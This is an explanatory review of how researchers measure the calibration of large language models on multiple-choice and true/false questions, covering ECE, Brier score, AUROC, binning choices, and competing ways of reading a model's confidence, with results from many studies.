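# Calibration of large language models on multiple-choice and true/false questions

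## What calibration means and how it is measured

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Given a question with a fixed set of options, it can produce an answer and a confidence, which is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely that answer is to be correct. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The model is overconfident if only 60% of those answers are correct, and underconfident if 95% are.

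Long before language models existed, weather forecasters checked their calibration by seeing whether it rained on 70% of the days when they had forecast a 70% chance of rain. The same check is easiest to run on a language model when questions have fixed options, because the answer key identifies the correct option and researchers can look up the probability of every possible answer.

Developers seldom publish calibration results. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Most of the evidence therefore comes from separate research papers, which measure calibration in different ways even though they use the same terms.

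### Tokens, probabilities and prompts

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here z_i is the score of token i. If the only tokens were A, B, C and D, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. Dividing all the scores by a number called the temperature before this step flattens the probabilities if the temperature is above 1 and sharpens them if it is below 1.

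In the lettered format, the prompt shows a question with all its options, labelled (A), (B) and so on, and the model answers with a letter. The probability of each letter as the next token serves as the model's confidence in that option. Some probability always goes to other tokens, so researchers usually divide each letter's probability by the total for all the letters, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Researchers can also obtain confidence in other ways, such as having the model write it out as text, and the metrics below work with any of them.

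Training on text alone produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant using example instructions, human preferences or other rewards. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a common pattern that post-trained models are more capable but overconfident, while their base versions are less accurate but better calibrated. A test can use a few-shot prompt, which places several solved examples before the question, or a zero-shot prompt, which has none.

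Five collections of questions come up again and again:

- MMLU has four-option questions that test knowledge of 57 subjects.
- BIG-bench is a large and very mixed collection of tasks, many of them multiple-choice.
- TruthfulQA asks about matters on which people hold common misconceptions.
- SciQ has four-option science questions.
- BoolQ has true/false questions on general knowledge.

### The definition and a worked example

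Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state perfect calibration as a conditional probability. Write Ŷ for the model's answer, Y for the correct one and P̂ for the confidence. Then

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

No finite test can check calibration directly at every confidence level, because even a thousand questions may yield only one answer with confidence 0.8137, and that answer is either right or wrong. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's mean confidence with its share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, an overconfident model's fall below it, and an underconfident model's rise above it. Guo and colleagues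 warn that the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may be based on only a few answers.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. An ECE of 0 is perfect.

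For example, a model might give five answers with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.6, and get three right in each bin. Accuracy is then 0.6 in both bins, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first and 0 in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so researchers subtract overall accuracy from mean confidence. Here that gives 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15, which equals the ECE only because the model is not underconfident in any bin. If all five answers at 0.6 had been right, the gap for those answers would be 0.4 and the ECE would be 0.35, but mean confidence minus accuracy would be 0.75 − 0.80 = −0.05. That difference would make a badly calibrated model look only slightly underconfident.

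The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares each gap before averaging, so that large gaps count for more:

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr)^2}$$

In the original example, the RMS calibration error is √(0.5 × 0.09), or about 0.21. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) notes that this error is never smaller than the ECE when both are computed with the same bins, so an RMS error from one paper is not directly comparable to an ECE from another.

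The Brier score needs no bins at all. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A right answer at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81; at 0.6 confidence, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The ten answers add up to 2.85, so the Brier score is 0.285. *AugMix* (2019) splits the Brier score into the squared RMS calibration error and a remainder, which is the average of a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy at each level of confidence. In the example, the squared calibration error is 0.045 and the remainder is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which add up to 0.285. The remainder shrinks only when the model separates questions it nearly always gets right from questions it nearly always gets wrong.

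The Brier score is also a proper score, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the true probability. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest at q = p. ECE is not a proper score, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can bring it close to zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

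The last of the standard metrics concerns order alone. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(\text{confidence when right} > \text{confidence when wrong})$$

Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and chance gives 0.5. Six of the ten answers are right and four are wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in six pairs, lower confidence in six, and equal confidence in twelve. The AUROC is 0.5 because the model was no more accurate at 0.9 confidence than at 0.6.

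### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. For example, a model that answers four-option questions at random and always reports a confidence of 0.25 is perfectly calibrated, because it is right a quarter of the time. Similarly, *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) describes a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every picture in a set of half dogs and half cats as "calibrated but not very useful".

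| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten answers above | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| Always confidence 0.6, right 60% of the time | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Random guesses at 0.25 on four options | 0.25 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| Confidence 0.99 when right, 0.98 when wrong | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 1 |

The model in the last row ranks its answers perfectly, so anyone who knew to set a threshold between 0.98 and 0.99 could catch every error. But its confidences are badly wrong as probabilities. Subtracting the same amount from all of them would remove most of the calibration error without changing the AUROC.

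Arguments for caring about calibration often conflate it with ranking, which means giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe two hypothetical models that are each right 90% of the time, one of which has lower confidence in its mistakes. That model is clearly more useful, but at least as much because of its ranking as its calibration. A model with the same accuracy that reported 0.9 for every answer would also be calibrated, but its confidence scores wouldn't help identify mistakes.

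Random guessing, in the third row, gets a Brier score of 0.19, which is better than the 0.285 of a model that is right more than twice as often. A low score can reflect low confidence on answers that are mostly wrong. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of calibration across languages, LLaMA 3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, at 0.42, but its second-best Brier score among the languages other than English, at 0.196. Its accuracy in Chinese had collapsed, and a wrong answer at confidence 0.42 adds only about 0.18 to the Brier sum. The paper advises against interpreting calibration metrics where accuracy is at or below chance, which seems right.

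### How the bins change the result

Guo and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each. Some papers put 100 predictions in each bin, and *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) added an eleventh bin for answers with a confidence of exactly 1. All of these papers call the result ECE or something similar.

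*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) compares the expected calibration error (ECE) from different binning methods on the same set of answers and confidence scores. GPT-5.2 answered MMLU questions and wrote down its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The ECE was 0.082 with ten equal-width bins and 0.051 with ten equal-count bins. Increasing the number of equal-width bins to 15 and then 20 raised the ECE to 0.095 and 0.102.

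Written confidences show extreme clustering because models reuse a few round numbers. Across MMLU, TruthfulQA and a set of mathematics problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were right. That one value contributes roughly 0.68 × 0.21 = 0.14 to the ECE of 0.15 reported by Dai and Wang, so the other hundred values on the scale add very little. Softmax probabilities are smoother, but they also cluster near the top. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) observed that one or two bins typically supply most of the ECE in image classifiers.

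Two statistical errors affect the ECE in opposite directions. Wide bins lower it by hiding miscalibration, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel. In the variant of the worked example where all five answers at 0.6 were right, putting all ten answers into one bin would cut the ECE from 0.35 to 0.05. Kumar and colleagues proved that binning can only make the calibration error look smaller than it is. For an image classifier, they found that the customary 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, when the true error was at least twice that.

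Small bins, on the other hand, make a model look less calibrated than it is. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 100 answers at 0.8 will typically miss the expected 80 right answers by about three by chance. Because ECE takes absolute values, these chance errors don't cancel out across bins. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (2021) puts the noise in a bin on the order of 1/√n_b, where n_b is the number of answers in the bin, so quadrupling that number halves the noise. An ECE of 0.03 on a test of a thousand questions may therefore be due entirely to chance.

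*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues for bins of equal count because the low equal-width bins are nearly empty and therefore unreliable. This is a good reason to distrust the left end of a reliability diagram, but a weaker objection to ECE, where a nearly empty bin has almost no weight. The better reason to use equal counts is that they divide the crowded top of the range, where wide bins would group very different answers together.

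Large differences in ECE can still support some conclusions if they are measured in the same way, but a difference of 0.03 between two papers that used different bins cannot. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, LLaMA 3's ECE outside English stayed between 0.228 and 0.233 as the number of bins changed from 10 to 25, and the gap between English and the other languages remained with every number of bins tested. Dai and Wang likewise found that their ranking of confidence scales was the same with 10, 15 and 20 bins.

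### The top answer or every option

A model assigns a probability to each option in a four-option question. The usual ECE tests only the highest, which is the model's confidence in the answer it gives. The alternative is to treat every option as a separate prediction, so that options given a probability of 0.1 should be correct 10% of the time. Kumar and colleagues motivate this with a medical diagnosis in which the patient's most likely condition is benign, but the predicted 10% chance of an aggressive cancer still needs to be accurate.

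The choice changes the number in a predictable way. Suppose that a question has k options, that the model is overconfident in its top option by an amount g, and that it spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other k − 1. Probabilities sum to 1, and so do the chances of being correct. Whatever excess the top option has, the others must lack between them, and each of them is too low by g/(k − 1) on average. If the top option and the others fall into different bins, the average gap over all k predictions is

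$$\frac{1}{k}\left[g + (k-1)\cdot\frac{g}{k-1}\right] = \frac{2g}{k}$$

The same model has a top-answer ECE of g and, with four options, an all-options ECE of g/2. For example, suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.70 to its top option and 0.10 to each of the other three, and its top option is right 58% of the time. The gap for the top option is 0.12. Each of the others is right 14% of the time on average, a gap of 0.04, so the all-options ECE is (0.12 + 3 × 0.04)/4 = 0.06. The two methods agree when there are two options, but with ten options the all-options ECE is a fifth of the top-answer ECE.

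In one paper, Kadavath and colleagues include every option in their calibration charts but count only top answers in their ECE, which they note makes the ECE larger. Comparing their charts with another group's top-answer diagrams will make their models' calibration look too favourable.

Pooling can hide miscalibration even when the calculation includes every option. A model might be overconfident when it picks A and underconfident when it picks D, and a single figure for all letters would blend the two. Nixon and colleagues measured this effect in image classification, where the classes are kinds of object. One classifier had an ECE of 0.067 in the ordinary calculation and 0.224 when they computed the error class by class.

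### The lowest possible top confidence

When the probabilities of k options sum to 1, the highest is at least 1/k, so the top confidence is at least 0.5 on a true/false question and at least 0.25 on a four-option question. This holds for letter probabilities after rescaling, and for written confidences if the model gives one for each option and the researcher rescales them, as Michael and colleagues did. A model that writes a single number for its chosen answer can go below this minimum, for example by writing 10 out of 100.

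The accuracy expected from guessing affects any comparison between formats. A model that guesses blindly but reports full confidence has an ECE of 0.5 on true/false questions, where it is right half the time, and 0.75 on four-option questions. The Brier score shifts the other way for a model that guesses blindly but reports its actual chance of being right. Its score falls from 0.25 with two options to 0.19 with four, so it seems to improve even though it is still guessing.

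Comparing raw ECE between question formats can mislead. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) found an ECE of 0.276 on the true/false version of one dataset, CARE-MI, and 0.426 on the four-option version. Dividing each figure by the ECE of a fully confident guesser, 0.5 for true/false and 0.75 for four options, gives 0.55 and 0.57, which removes nearly all of the difference. This calculation uses only two averages and assumes that the floor applied to the study's confidence scores. When the study varied the number of options directly, it found no clear relation with ECE, though it always put the correct answer last, which may have affected the results.

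Adding an option can also change how a model distributes its probability. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) gave three models 1,000 questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, once with four options and once with the original five. Accuracy fell for all three with the fifth option. A normalised measure of how widely the probability spreads over the options stayed level for Qwen-2.5 7B, fell by 0.029 for Gemma-2 9B, and rose by 0.213 for Llama-3 8B. Correcting for the floor therefore does not make two formats equivalent, because an extra option can change the spread much more in one model than in another.

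## Ways to read a model's confidence

At least five numbers can serve as a model's confidence in an answer, and they often differ. Some come from the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, others from the text it writes. One question from Kadavath and colleagues is enough to show how each works: "Who was the first president of the United States?", with the options (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson.

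### One question, five measures

For the letter probability, the prompt lists the three options and ends with "Answer:". Suppose the next token is B with probability 0.72, A with 0.06, C with 0.02, and something else, such as "The", with the remaining 0.20. Rescaling the three letter probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.72/0.80 = 0.90 for B. This takes one pass of the model over the prompt. The result compares the listed options only with each other, so it can be high even when all of them are bad.

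The likelihood of the full answer text uses the words of an option instead of its letter. The researcher appends "George Washington" to the prompt and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

$$P(a \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Here x is the prompt and a_1 to a_T are the tokens of the answer. If the model gives "George" a probability of 0.5 and then gives "Washington" 0.9, the likelihood of "George Washington" is 0.45. This is the chance that the model would write exactly these words, not the chance that they are correct. Kadavath and colleagues point out that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are equally good answers, and any probability the model gives them leaves less for "George Washington".

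Longer answers also tend to have lower likelihoods, because every extra token multiplies the result by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer has a likelihood of 0.81 and a ten-token answer 0.35. Length normalization replaces the product with the geometric mean, P(a | x)^(1/T), which is 0.9 in both cases. But the geometric mean is not a probability, and the scores of competing answers can add up to more than 1. For example, two competing two-token answers, each with a likelihood of 0.45, would both score 0.67.

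Normalizing the likelihood can greatly change the measured calibration error. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3 on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions. The ECE was 0.071 with the plain likelihood and 0.377 with the normalized one, although both had the same AUROC. When GPT-3 wrote out its reasoning before answering, the plain likelihood gave an ECE within 0.001 of the model's accuracy on four of five datasets. The plain likelihood of a long text is a product of many token probabilities, so it is almost zero, and a confidence of almost zero on every answer gives an ECE almost equal to accuracy. Xiong and colleagues also tried a version that avoids this problem by using only the tokens that state the result.

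P(True) tests one proposed answer at a time. The prompt contains the question, a proposed answer such as "George Washington", and the choices (A) True and (B) False. The model's confidence in the proposed answer is the probability it assigns to the letter A. The P(True) values of the three options don't have to add up to 1, so all of them can be low. Each proposed answer requires another pass through the model. Kadavath and colleagues also tested a version that takes more compute, in which they first showed the model five of its own sampled answers to the question. This improved the results on short-answer tasks.

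Researchers can read a model's stated confidence from its text alone. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked models for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct", and a model might reply with "George Washington" and "0.95". This adds only a few tokens, but the number is itself predicted text and need not match the probability of the answer. A model can also choose a phrase such as "almost certain", which researchers must convert to a number. Tian and colleagues did this with a survey of 123 people, and also by measuring how often answers with each phrase were right on a separate set of questions.

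Agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. If four out of five replies name Washington, the confidence is 0.8. When a model answers with a letter straight away, agreement at temperature 1 approaches the letter's unrescaled probability as the number of samples grows. When it reasons first, agreement also reflects how often different lines of reasoning reach the same answer.

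| Measure | What the researcher reads | Cost | Token probabilities needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probability | Probability of each letter as the next token | One pass | Yes |
| Likelihood of the full text | Probability of every token in an option | One pass per option | Yes |
| P(True) | Probability of "true" for a proposed answer | One extra pass per proposed answer | Yes, unless estimated by sampling |
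| Stated confidence | A number or phrase in the reply | A few extra tokens | No |
| Agreement | Share of replies with the same answer | One full reply per sample | No |

When a company hides its models' token probabilities, researchers can still use stated confidence and agreement, or estimate the probabilities by sampling. Many commercial models gave no token probabilities in 2023, so Tian and colleagues estimated both the probability of an answer and P(True) from how often each reply came up. They used ten samples to estimate the probability of an answer, which gives only a rough figure. If the true probability is 0.7, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.14.

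Sampling settings can also distort the estimate. For Claude, Tian and colleagues kept the default "top-p" of 0.7, which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.7. A letter with a probability of 0.72 would then be sampled every time, and the model's confidence in it would appear to be 1.

Another measure that needs only text is whether a model keeps its answer when told to think again. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested this on 187 questions about cause and effect. After the instruction "Please think again carefully", Mistral Large 2 kept 13% of its answers. It kept 98% when the researchers first asked for a confidence score and then explained that they always ask the model to double-check. For GPT-4-turbo, the share rose from 39% to 65%. The results change too much with the wording of the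 request for this to be a direct measure of how sure the model is.

### Stated confidence against token probabilities

Which of these measures is best calibrated was already in dispute in 2023. Tian and colleagues tested assistants trained on human preferences and concluded that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, which they estimated by sampling. They asked open questions, including SciQ questions without their options, and either asked for one guess or asked for four guesses with a probability for each and used the most probable. These are the ECEs on SciQ:

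| Model | Share of ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, best of four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Simply asking for a probability made little difference to the GPT models and made both Claude models worse. The large gains came from asking for four guesses, which improved the size of the probabilities but not how well they ranked the answers. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate a model would be if it answered only the questions it was most confident about. On that measure, four guesses beat sampling only for GPT-3.5, and only narrowly, by 0.763 to 0.752.

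Xiong and colleagues were more pessimistic about stated confidence, which mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Its average ECE over eight tasks ranged from 0.520 for GPT-3 to 0.180 for GPT-4. Measuring confidence by agreement among five samples worked better in their main comparison. For GPT-3.5, it lowered average ECE over five datasets from 0.250 to 0.187 and raised average AUROC from 0.564 to 0.730.

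The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Xiong and colleagues also tried Tian and colleagues' method of asking for several guesses and a stated confidence in them. On two MMLU subjects, professional law and business ethics, this calibrated GPT-3.5 better than agreement did, with ECEs of 0.167 and 0.124 compared with 0.260 and 0.207. Agreement was still better at ranking answers, with a higher AUROC on both subjects.

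Which method had the lower ECE could also depend on the prompt. On the same two subjects, law and business ethics, Xiong and colleagues compared GPT-3's stated confidence with the probability of its answer tokens. Stated confidence had the lower ECE when the prompt asked for several guesses, and the higher ECE when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. The differences in law were under 0.02, but in business ethics the ECE of stated confidence was 0.09 lower with the first prompt and 0.05 higher with the second.

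Models from 2024 were still overconfident. Pawitan and Holmes gave GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo 250 questions on whether an argument was logically valid. Both models rated their confidence at 100 for every answer, although fewer than three-quarters were right. GPT-4o's scores were more informative on questions about cause and effect, where 80% of the answers it scored at 95 or more were right, compared with 60% of the others. Pawitan and Holmes also found that token probabilities only partly explained the scores.

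### The same answers in three contexts

A new prompt usually changes a model's answers as well as its confidence, which makes comparisons between prompts hard to interpret. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, solved this by keeping the answers fixed. They tested five open assistants with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. The questions came from SciQ, TruthfulQA, four subjects of MMLU, and TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions. The main experiment left out the answer options. It covered all 20 pairings of model and dataset, with 734 to 1,155 questions in each.

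Each model wrote one guess and one probability in response to Tian and colleagues' prompt. Kim and Kang kept the guess, the stated probability and the mark for correctness, and then computed the length-normalized likelihood of that same guess in three contexts. The contexts differ in what comes before the guess in the chat template, the set of markers that divides a prompt into a user's turn and an assistant's turn:

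- In the bare context, the user's turn holds the question and "Answer:", and the guess opens the assistant's turn.
- In the "Answer:" slot, the user's turn holds only the question, and the assistant's turn opens with "Answer:" and then the guess.
- In the "Guess:" slot, the user's turn holds the original prompt asking for a guess and a probability, and the assistant's turn opens with "Guess:". This is where the model actually wrote the guess.

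| Average over 20 settings | Bare context | "Answer:" slot | "Guess:" slot | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token score | 0.149 | 0.185 | 0.732 | – |
| ECE | 0.309 | 0.297 | 0.308 | 0.433 |
| AUROC | 0.568 | 0.549 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

In each setting, Kim and Kang subtracted the ECE of the token score from that of stated confidence. Moving from the bare context to the "Guess:" slot changed this gap by an average of 0.287 in absolute terms, nearly as much as its average size in the bare context, 0.304. The average ECE in the table hardly changes because the changes went in both directions and largely canceled out.

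Whether the "Guess:" slot improved the token score's calibration depended on accuracy. For a model that is right 70% of the time, raising the mean token score from 0.149 to 0.732 takes it from 0.55 too low to only 0.03 too high. For a model that is right 30% of the time, the same increase takes it from 0.15 too low to 0.43 too high. In the results, the token score was better calibrated in the "Guess:" slot in eight of ten cases with accuracy above 50%, and in none with accuracy below 50%.

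The context also changed the ranking of the answers, which a uniform rise in scores could not do. The token score had a higher AUROC in the "Guess:" slot in all 20 settings. On average, stated confidence ranked answers better than token scores from the bare context but worse than token scores from the "Guess:" slot. The context changed which measure was better in eight settings by ECE and in eight by AUROC, counting only switches too large to attribute to chance. In three larger Qwen models and a larger Ministral model, with up to 72 billion parameters, the ECE gap shifted by an average of 0.306 to 0.359. The average shift in base models was 0.140.

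Moving "Answer:" into the assistant's turn changed the ECE gap by only 0.031. Adding an instruction to give a short guess and nothing else changed it by a further 0.175. A plausible reason is that an assistant given a bare question tends to begin with a full sentence, so a short answer gets little probability as the start of the reply, even when the assistant would go on to give that answer.

The "Guess:" slot also has a built-in advantage, because the model picked its guess in that slot by taking the most likely token at each step. Kim and Kang checked this with a second set of answers, which the models wrote in response to the short-guess instruction. The ECE gap for these answers still shifted by 0.181 between the bare context and the "Guess:" slot, so the way the guess was picked can't explain the whole effect.

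### Why a letter is less sensitive

Kim and Kang repeated the experiment on SciQ and MMLU with four lettered options. The ECE gap shifted by 0.071 on average, or by 0.027 without Qwen3.5-9B. The shift for Qwen3.5-9B was 0.343 on SciQ and 0.148 on MMLU, and it was 0.057 or less for every other model. The measure with the better AUROC never changed.

Comparing 0.071 with 0.287 exaggerates the benefit of letters, because even the bare lettered prompts included an instruction to answer with only a letter. The closest free-form comparison is between the instruction to give only a short guess and the "Guess:" slot, where the shift was 0.113. Much of the apparent stability therefore comes from specifying the form of the answer. The datasets also differ, since the free-form average includes TriviaQA and TruthfulQA.

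The probability of a fixed letter should still be less sensitive to context than that of free text, because a letter is normally a single token with no alternative wordings to share its probability, and the model sees the same options in every context. The probabilities probably also had less room to change, because the models answered 65% to 96% of these questions correctly and letter probabilities tend to be close to 1 at that accuracy. However, Qwen3.5-9B had both the highest accuracy and the largest shifts, so neither high accuracy nor a lettered format guarantees a stable score.

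Stated confidence can depend on an answer's wording as well as its correctness. Kim and Kang inserted answers of their choice after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability. On TriviaQA, the model gave the standard form of a correct answer 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form. Across the four datasets, it gave the correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question.

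These results weaken any general claim about whether stated confidence or token probabilities are better calibrated. They show that two careful studies could reach opposite conclusions from the same model and the same answers. They don't show whether Tian or Xiong was right, because both papers relied mainly on repeated samples for the comparison, and the experiment did not include closed models or reasoning before the answer. Kim and Kang also reviewed 15 comparisons from twelve papers. Of the eleven that gave the prompt behind their probability-based measure, five also asked for confidence in that prompt and six did not.

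When a model has to decide whether to trust its own answer, it makes sense to read the token score from the prompt that produced the answer. Any correction to the scores has to be fitted on the same prompt. When Kim and Kang fitted a correction in one context and applied it in the other, the Brier score got worse in all 20 settings.

### When the first token is not the answer

Using letter probabilities as a measure of confidence assumes that the model's reply begins with an answer letter. Assistants often begin with a word such as "Sure" and give the letter later. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.90 as the first token, C has 0.03 and the other three letters have 0.01 between them. Rescaling the four letter probabilities to sum to 1 gives C a confidence of 0.75. But the full reply might still be "Sure, the answer is A", because the letter probabilities after "Sure, the answer is" can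 be very different from those at the start of the reply.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the letter with the highest first-token probability differs from the option chosen in the written reply. They gave six assistants MMLU questions with an instruction to "only give a single letter", and showed each question ten times with the options in different orders. A trained classifier identified the option chosen in each written reply.

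| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy of written answer | Accuracy of first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

A model's first-token probabilities and its written answers can be about equally accurate and still disagree on many questions. For Mixtral, the two methods differed by only 0.4 points in accuracy but disagreed on 9% of questions. Refusals account for some of the disagreement. The smallest Llama 2 model refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, but its first-token probabilities still gave an answer to each one.

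Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch for most models but did not remove it, and an example could make it worse. Wang and colleagues also tested opinion-survey questions, using a prompt with an example that ended in "Answer: C". With this prompt, the first-token method chose C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, compared with 32% when the prompt only told the model to start with a letter. The model's written replies were spread much more evenly across the options.

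*Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were also more robust than first-token choices to changes in the prompt. The two were about equally robust for Mistral, the only model tested whose written answers matched its first-token choices.

Neither paper measured calibration, but if the first-token choice differs from the written answer, a reliability diagram built from letter probabilities describes answers that users never see. Researchers can avoid this by using the letter's probability where it appears in the reply. They can also check the letters' total probability before rescaling. In the "Sure" example, that total is only 0.04, so the confidence of 0.75 describes replies that the model would rarely give.

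## Lettered options, written-out answers and open questions

Researchers can ask a model the same question in at least four formats, which differ in whether the prompt shows the options and in what counts as the answer.

| Format | Options in the prompt? | What counts as the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lettered | Yes, each with a letter | A letter |
| Written-out, options shown | Yes | The full text of an option |
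| Written-out, options scored separately | No | The option whose full text scores highest |
| Open | No | Whatever the model writes |

Having the model answer with an option's full text instead of its letter changes only the form of the answer, while scoring each option separately also removes the list of options from the prompt. Some comparisons make both changes at once, so it's unclear from them which change mattered.

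### Letter probabilities in 2022

The main evidence that letter probabilities can be well calibrated comes from Kadavath and colleagues, who tested four base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic in 2022. Their lettered prompt put "Question:" before the question, "Choices:" before the options and "Answer:" at the end.

The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on all of BIG-bench's multiple-choice tasks taken together. It was also well calibrated on MMLU, TruthfulQA, the logic test LogiQA, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. LogiQA was hard for these models, so good calibration did not require easy questions. Within BIG-bench, Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between a task's accuracy and its calibration error.

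The overall result hides some exceptions. The paper's appendix shows a group of BIG-bench tasks that have many questions and fairly bad calibration.

Calibration was usually good with no solved examples in the prompt, and five examples improved it. The examples came from the same test as the question, and for BIG-bench from the same task. They showed the model both how to write its answer and what kind of question to expect, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Kadavath and colleagues plotted the calibration errors without listing their values, so the comparison shows the direction of the effect more clearly than its size.

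They also tried a variety of formats, after an earlier study of DeepMind's model Gopher had found promising calibration on MMLU. Choosing a format after trying several can make the results look better than they are, but this one worked on five very different collections of questions, so a lucky choice is an unlikely explanation.

### Writing the answer out

BIG-bench's default format also lists the options, but it puts the word "choice:" before each one instead of a letter. The model must write out the full text of its answer. Kadavath and colleagues found worse calibration in this format than with lettered options.

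Kadavath and colleagues say letters should help because the model sees the exact wording of each option before choosing, and because each option corresponds to a single token. The comparison with BIG-bench's default format supports only the reason about tokens, because the default prompt shows the options too. Kadavath and colleagues call it crucial to show the options, but they present this as an expectation, not an experimental result.

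The expectation is based on how a model splits an answer's probability among different wordings. Suppose a model that isn't shown the options gives a total probability of 0.80 to all the ways of naming Washington, but only 0.10 to "George Washington". It gives 0.06 to "Barack Obama" and 0.04 to "Michael Jackson". A researcher who scores just these three options and rescales the scores to sum to 1 gets a confidence of 0.10/0.20 = 0.50 for Washington. Counting every way of naming him would give 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89.

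In this example the measured confidence is too low, but it can also be too high. If a wrong answer has many wordings and the correct one has few, the correct option gets a larger share than it should. The size of the error depends on how each option is phrased, so no single adjustment to all of a model's confidences can remove it. Having the model answer with a letter avoids this problem, although models can favour certain letters regardless of content.

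Showing the options should reduce this competition, because the model can copy the listed wording. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, listed the options in the prompt, labelled (A), (B) and so on, but still scored the models on each option's full text. They computed the probability of each option's words and rescaled the results to sum to 1.

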